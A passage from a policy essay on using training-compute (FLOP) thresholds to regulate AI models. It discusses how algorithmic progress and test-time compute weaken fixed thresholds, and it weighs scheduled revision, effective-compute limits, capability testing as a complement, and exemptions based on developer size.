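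The draft treaty does the opposite, applying its harshest measure at a lower threshold than the EU uses for tests and reports. With the same invented probabilities, a ban at 10^24 FLOP still makes sense if the harm is at least 400 times as large as in that example, and people who think superintelligence could kill everyone would put it higher than that. Someone who rejects the ban may therefore agree with its supporters about how likely a given model is to be dangerous, but disagree about how much harm a dangerous model or the ban itself would do.

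### Why a fixed number stops working

A fixed threshold becomes less accurate in two ways. As developers buy more compute, more models exceed it, including ordinary ones. On the forecast above, the number of models over 10^26 FLOP grows from 2 to 81 in under four years. Algorithmic progress also lets developers train dangerous models with less compute than the threshold. If methods improve threefold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take less than 10^25 in just over two years. At Ho's tenfold rate, that drop will take one year.

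Even the draft treaty's low cap would weaken at these rates. By the end of 2028, threefold annual progress would let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP match one that took more than 5 × 10^25 FLOP in April 2025. The draft therefore also restricts research on better algorithms, which would slow this progress but requires governments to police research as well as data centres.

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues from more efficient training methods that FLOP thresholds are futile. It also complains that most well-known commercial developers don't publish their training compute. The second problem is much easier to solve, because a law can require disclosure. Regulators would still have to say what counts, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* notes a lack of clarity about how to measure FLOP for different systems. (The paper itself describes the unit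 as operations per second, which is a speed and not a total.)

Limits on training compute can also miss compute used after the main training run. A developer could stop just below a threshold and then improve the model with more training, unless the law adds the two amounts together. The draft treaty addresses this with a separate limit on later training. Test-time compute is harder to cover because users can decide how much to use on each answer after the model is on sale. Suppose that using ten times as much compute on an answer helps as much as tripling the training compute. A model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP would then perform like one trained with 1.2 × 10^25 for anyone willing to pay for the extra compute, even though its training stayed below the EU's threshold.

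### Revising, testing and exempting

Regulators can revise the compute threshold on a schedule. If methods become three times as efficient each year and reviews are two years apart, the threshold will be about nine times too high just before each review. A regulator who fears missing a dangerous model should therefore set it at the level that will be right just before the next review, about 1.1 × 10^24 instead of 10^25, and accept that it will cover more harmless models at first. The draft treaty would let its oversight body adjust the thresholds as it learns about trends in AI.

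Regulators also need to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold over time. A threshold meant to stop models from helping people make biological weapons should fall as methods improve, while one meant to cover only the few most advanced models, whatever their capabilities, should rise as the frontier moves. *Training Compute Thresholds* put the frontier at 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in May 2024, and Grok 4 was well past that range fourteen months later.

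A law could instead set its limit in effective compute, which adjusts automatically for better methods. *Training Compute Thresholds* discusses this option, but nobody can measure the adjustment well enough for a court. Over two years, Ho's 80 per cent interval for algorithmic progress gives a correction of between 4-fold and 2,500-fold, and a developer near the limit would have strong reason to dispute it.

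Capability tests avoid this problem because they directly measure what a model can do, and they can account for test-time compute if the testers use enough of it. But nobody can test a model before it exists, whereas a developer can estimate training compute before the run begins. Tests also go out of date, and a developer may test badly if an unfavorable result would bring new duties.

Compute thresholds and model testing work better together. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests that compute may be most useful as an initial filter for models that need closer examination. Suppose a test costs 1 unit per model, full duties cost 10, and one model in ten fails the test. Testing all 165 models forecast to exceed 10^25 FLOP, and imposing full duties on those that fail, would cost 330. Imposing full duties on all 81 models above 10^26 without testing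 them would cost 810 and would miss every dangerous model between the two thresholds. If the test is reliable, a low threshold with testing can therefore be both cheaper and more cautious than a high threshold without it.

Legislators can also limit duties to large developers, for example by revenue or by total spending on compute. This spares universities and small companies, and large companies stay covered even as better algorithms reduce the compute they need. But revenue can change a lot between yearly assessments. Anthropic's rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Size is also a better guide to whether a developer can afford the paperwork than to whether it has built something dangerous, and small developers will be able to build more capable models as the compute requirement falls. Exempting them from lengthy annual reports is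 therefore easier to defend than exempting them from the duty to report a serious incident.
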